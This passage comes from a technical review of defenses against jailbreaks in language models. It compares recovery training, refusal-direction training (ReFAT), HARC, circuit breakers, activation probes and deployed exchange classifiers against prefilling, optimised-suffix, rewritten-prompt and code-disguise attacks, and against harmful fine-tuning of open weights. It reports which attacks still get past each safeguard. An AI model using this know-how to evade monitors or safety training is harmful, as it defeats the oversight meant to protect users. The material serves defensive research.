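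Zhang and colleagues tested much longer openings. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write long answers to harmful requests, averaging over 3,500 tokens, and used the first part of each answer as the forced text. After 500 forced tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of requests, depending on the test set, while the version without it refused at most 1.3%. The training therefore had a partial effect well beyond 100 tokens.

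The same model did badly against attacks that rewrite the prompt. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time with recovery training and 92% without it. This fits poorly with the priming account, since a model that has learned to abandon harmful answers should also abandon one it began under AutoDAN. The training may not have generalised. In the training examples, a harmful answer to a plain request breaks off, and the model may treat an answer written inside an elaborate prompt quite differently. Recovery training did help Llama-2 against prompt attacks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

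Recovery training is also easy to undo by accident. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless data, the Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 forced tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

### Restarting the reply

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Any-Depth Alignment, needs no change to the model's weights. At regular intervals, the software copies the unfinished reply and adds to the copy the template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original.

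Gemma 2 9B refused 79.2% to 93.6% of requests this way after 500 forced tokens, compared with almost none normally. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95%. The harmful text was still in the context when the models refused, so it can't have removed their ability to refuse.

Both accounts can explain why the inserted tokens help. The tokens may break the continuation, as overwriting the activations at the start of the reply did in Kwon's experiments. Or the refusal signal may be weak in the middle of a reply and return at the tokens where safety training taught the model to produce it.

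Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations at the inserted tokens, so that the software could stop a harmful reply without waiting for the model to refuse. The probe stopped nearly every prefilled answer at depths up to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma 2, it cut the success rate of four prompt attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, from an average of more than 50% to 2%. A probe on the last ordinary token of the reply was consistently less accurate.

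The probe also worked on a distilled DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the software restarted its reply. That model must have represented the harm in a form that a simple classifier could detect, even though this representation often didn't make it refuse.

### Restoring the refusal signal

The suppression account has a more direct test behind its main defense. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, collected prompts that had successfully jailbroken Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The prompts came from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written templates. They then reset the refusal signal during each attack:

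$$h \leftarrow h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}.$$

The first two terms are the usual ablation of the refusal direction. The last term adds back $\bar{r}$, the average signal for the same kind of harmful request without an attack. The reset effectively disabled all four attacks, and Yu and colleagues observed no loss in the quality of the models' text.

This comes closer to the restoration test than most prefilling or role-play experiments because it resets the signal to the average level it has without an attack. The result therefore counts against pure priming. Resetting a random direction in the same way would be a useful control.

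The result doesn't rule out that the model failed to recognise the harm, because the direction may represent harm as well as refusal. The researchers describe it as a predictor of how harmful the input is. Resetting the direction could therefore let the model recognise a disguised request as harmful, and the model would then refuse as usual.

### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues turned this result into a training method, ReFAT. It fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while the refusal direction is missing from its activations for part of the time. If $H$ stands for the model's activations and $R$ for the refusal direction at each layer, the loss for a request $x$ with refusal $y$ is

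$$-p \log P(y \mid x, H - R) - (1 - p)\log P(y \mid x, H),$$

where $p$ is the probability of removing the direction.

In the earlier two-coordinate example, a harmful request sets both coordinates to 2, and the model refuses if they add up to more than 3. ReFAT might teach the model to set the second coordinate to 4, so that deleting the first no longer prevents refusal. But deleting the second would leave only 2, and the model would not refuse. Yu and colleagues deal with this by recomputing the direction every four training steps.

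The next table compares ReFAT with two other ways of training on refusals. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data without removing the refusal direction. Continuous adversarial training disturbs the input in whatever way most encourages a harmful answer, and doesn't use the refusal direction. The figures are attack success rates, averaged over three judge models.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Human-written | Direction deleted |
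|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary refusals | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Continuous adversarial | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-7B | None added | 61.4% | 38.4% | 26.2% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary refusals | 54.7% | 29.5% | 9.9% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-7B | Continuous adversarial | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.4% | 64.4% |
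| Gemma-7B | ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 9.9% | 18.8% |

Removing the refusal direction during training clearly matters, because training on the same refusals without removing it barely helped against GCG. ReFAT also did much better than the other methods against attackers who delete the refusal direction, which is unsurprising because it trains against that attack. However, continuous adversarial training did about as well as ReFAT against GCG. The GCG results show that training under adversarial perturbations helps, but they give little reason to think the perturbations have to target refusal.

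The trained models' replies suggest that part of the benefit comes from an ability to start refusing partway through a reply. With the refusal direction deleted, the original Llama often opened in a friendly tone and went on to give a harmful answer. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the ReFAT version opened in a similar tone but then declined. The priming account would also predict that this helps. Yu and colleagues didn't test prefilling attacks, which would have shown how far the ability extends.

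Many of the GCG prompts that still worked on Llama led it to answer in another language or in heavy slang. The researchers suggest this is because they computed the refusal direction from instructions in standard English.

### Varied refusals

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) connects the refusal direction to the first words of the refusals that safety training teaches. In OLMo-2 1B, the training signal from the first token of refusals accounted for the refusal direction. When many refusals started the same way, this signal was concentrated in a few dimensions, which made refusal easier to remove.

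Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure its strength along each of its main directions, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

A matrix with singular values of 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of about 1.2, while one with three equal singular values has a stable rank of 3. Fine-tuning on refusals with varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove by deleting a single vector.

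This suggests that prefilling and deletion both work partly because training teaches models a few stock opening phrases. The evidence is a case study of one small model, so larger models may differ.

### Tying refusal to harm

HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, is meant for prompts that leave the harm signal intact but weaken refusal, or the reverse. It tries to make both signals appear together. For a harmful prompt, the added loss is

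$$L_h = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how closely the activations line up with the harm and refusal directions, and $m$ is the level that training aims for. With an invented $m$ of 0.5, a prompt with a harm reading of 0.4 and a refusal reading of 0.1 has a loss of $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$. A second loss pushes both readings to zero or below on harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues apply the same losses to the first 32 tokens of the reply.

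The formula adds separate penalties for the harm and refusal signals, so it raises each signal on its own and doesn't require the harm signal to cause refusal. The researchers acknowledge that training links the two only indirectly.

They compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data and with circuit breakers, which train a model to move its activations on harmful material away from their original values. Circuit breakers are meant to prevent a coherent harmful answer from forming, whether or not the model refuses. The first four numeric columns show attack success. PAP is an attack that rewrites requests as persuasive arguments.

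| Model | Method | PAIR | PAP | DeepInception | CodeAttack | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning, same data | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Circuit breakers | 11.7% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 27.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
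| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning, same data | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 51.5% | 48.3% | 64.7% | 39.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Fine-tuning on the same data stopped PAIR about as well as HARC did in both models, so the coupling can't have contributed much there. It seems to have helped more against PAP in Qwen and against DeepInception. Models trained with HARC also refuse far fewer harmless requests than models given ordinary fine-tuning, but this may be due to a separate term in HARC that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

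The CodeAttack column is the most informative. Its prompts had looked close to harmless on both readings, so HARC had little signal to strengthen, and the attack remained much more successful than the others. This result would be expected if the model did not recognise the harm in the prompts. HARC was somewhat more effective at larger scale, lowering CodeAttack's success from 68.8% to 24.2% in Llama-3.1-70B.

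Coupling at only the prompt or only the reply lowered attack success about as much as coupling at both. If jailbreaks succeed because refusal returns too late in the reply, we might expect strengthening refusal there to lower attack success further. Coupling at both positions mainly helped by reducing refusals of harmless requests.

### Disrupting the harmful content

Circuit breakers are meant to make a model unable to write harmful content, which would protect it both from attacks that prime the answer and from attacks that suppress refusal. The defense therefore doesn't follow naturally from either account. The training disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content, so it works only if the model represents that content as harmful.

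Circuit breakers lowered average attack success from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen. The gap may reflect how well the training settings suited each model rather than a real difference in how the attacks work. The figures also come from Chua and colleagues, who compared circuit breakers with their own competing method.

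Another method of this kind, RepBend, shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough. It cut average attack success on Qwen to 1.9%, but the model then refused every harmless request in XSTest.

### Reading harm from the prompt

A monitor can act on the harm signal without waiting for the model to refuse. Latent Guard, a classifier by Zhao and colleagues, detects this signal in the activation at the end of the user's request. It matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, across several kinds of jailbreak. This result is favorable because Latent Guard uses activations that the protected model computes anyway.

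Kwon's probe at the end of the prompt can serve as a similar monitor. It flagged every harmful request under a prefilling attack and no ordinary instructions. The prefilled words can't change the probe's input, so this result only measures how well the probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Existing classifiers that check user input are immune to prefilling for the same reason.

The perfect score also depends on familiar phrasing, since the probe gave much lower scores to harmful requests from another source. The monitor flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless requests that sound dangerous. Training it on a wider mix of harmful requests made it more sensitive but raised this false alarm rate to 64%.

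Even a 12% false-alarm rate would be a problem in practice. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 100 harmful ones, a monitor that caught every harmful request would raise 100 correct alarms and 120 false ones.

The same direction worked less well for forcing refusals than for raising an alarm, because adding it at every position also made the model refuse many harmless requests.

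Prompt monitors should do worse against attacks that change the request. Latent Guard's success on persuasion attacks shows that monitors can still work if the harm signal remains. CodeAttack's low harm reading suggests that a monitor would often miss this attack.

### Classifiers in deployed systems

Companies can also check the reply while the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the prompt and the reply separately. Attackers got past it by spreading a request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model write answers that looked harmless without the prompt.

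The researchers replaced this with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. They found that requests split into pieces often became detectable once the model began reassembling them in its reply. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the concept of a bomb only after writing out the hidden word.

The newest version begins with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activations. The probe has to judge unfinished text, but the training labels describe whole exchanges, so the harmless start of a harmful exchange would carry the wrong label. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens and weight each position $t$ by

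$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. With $\tau = 1$ and scores of 0, 0 and 3, the last position gets about 91% of the weight. The probe therefore learns mainly from the point where the harm becomes clear.

If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In shadow tests on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Combining the scores helped because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

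Testers then tried to jailbreak each version. A serious failure here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per 100,000 | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
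| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of trying, no one found an attack on the newest system that got all eight questions answered at that level of detail. The ranking of the systems is less certain, because failures are so rare and the systems protected different models. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 failures on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The drop in computation is much clearer.

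The system doesn't depend on why the model would have complied. The outside classifier doesn't use the model's refusal signal, and the probe only needs the model to represent harm somewhere in the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defense is perfectly robust, and adaptive attackers have beaten many published defenses.

### Results by type of attack

In the table, M marks a measured result and P marks a prediction based on how the defense works, even if someone has tested it elsewhere. Arrows show attack success before and after the defense.

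| Defense | Prefilling | Optimised suffix | Rewritten prompt | Request disguised as code | Attacker who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking prefilled text | P: stops it | P: no effect | P: no effect | P: no effect | P: no effect |
| Recovery training | M: 57.0% → 4.5% | M: 65.6% → 19.0% | M: 92% → 94% (AutoDAN, Gemma 2) | P: partial | M: harmful fine-tuning still works |
| Probe at reinserted template tokens | M: stops nearly all | M: four attacks, over 50% → 2% on average | M: included in the same average | P: works if the reply looks harmful | M: about 90% refusal after harmful fine-tuning of Gemma 2 |
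| ReFAT | P: partial | M: 61.4% → 11.6% | M: 38.4% → 8.8% (PAIR) | P: little effect | M: 92.8% → 18.8% when the attacker deletes the direction |
| HARC | P: partial | P: works if harm stays represented | M: 47.0% → 6.0% (PAIR) | M: 35.0% → 29.0% | M: about 160 harmful examples undo it |
| Circuit breakers | P: works | P: works | M: 47.0% → 11.7% (PAIR) | M: 35.0% → 27.7% | P: further training undoes it |
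| Harm monitor on the prompt | M: 100% caught on familiar phrasing | P: weaker | M: 75% caught (persuasion, Qwen2) | P: often misses it | P: attacker switches it off |
| Deployed exchange classifier | P: works | P: works | M: one serious failure in 198,000 mixed attempts | P: works if the exchange looks harmful | P: attacker switches it off |

The rows use different models, requests and judges, so readers can't use them to rank the defenses. They are more useful for seeing where each defense fails.

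The clearest contrast is in recovery training, which works very well when the attacker writes the opening of the answer, partly against suffixes, and hardly at all against AutoDAN in Gemma. If priming were the main mechanism in all these attacks, the results should have been more similar. Methods aimed at suppression work against a wider range of prompt attacks, but they work poorly or haven't been tested when the request is well disguised.

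### Why a working defense may not confirm its account

A defense can succeed for a reason its designers didn't have in mind. As in the toy calculation, a strong enough push towards refusal stops a jailbreak, whether the jailbreak works by priming or by suppression. Recovery training, ReFAT and HARC all strengthen refusal in some part of the computation, so each could stop both kinds of attack.

Other defenses act on both mechanisms. Head competition steering strengthens refusal and counteracts continuation, while hijacking suppression weakens everything a suffix contributes. ShallowDefend gives the model a decision to continue from. This uses priming to protect the model, but it doesn't show that priming caused the original failure.

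The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change one ingredient. Yu and colleagues kept the refusals the same and added only the missing direction, and GCG succeeded far less often. This is good evidence that ordinary refusal training leaves models too dependent on a fragile signal. It is weaker evidence that suffixes attack only that signal, because continuous adversarial training also worked well.

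A fairer comparison would train copies of one model on the same refusals, some with recovery examples and some with the refusal direction removed, and test every copy on prefilling, suffixes and rewritten prompts. The priming account predicts that recovery examples would help more against all three attacks. The suppression account predicts that removing the direction would help more against rewritten prompts, though recovery examples might still help more against prefilling.

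### Open weights

A company that serves a model can reject prefilled text, monitor activations and stop a reply halfway through. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can remove all of these defenses, a limitation Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

Safety training stays in the weights, but an attacker can change the weights by fine-tuning the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens of the reply, where the original safety training had also changed them most.

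They then tried limiting how far fine-tuning could change those tokens. Their method multiplies the usual training push at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model and $\pi_\theta$ is the model during fine-tuning. A larger $\beta_t$ means a tighter limit. Suppose fine-tuning has made a token ten times more likely. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, the remaining push is about 2% of normal. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value used after the fifth token, it is about 89%.

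With this limit, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers in Llama-2 to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. In most cases, the models still learned harmless tasks about as well. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could impose the limit, but someone with their own copy of the weights can use an ordinary training objective instead.

Latent Guard should keep working after harmful fine-tuning, because Zhao and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of harmfulness survives it. This would help companies that let customers fine-tune models on their servers, since they could keep running the guard.
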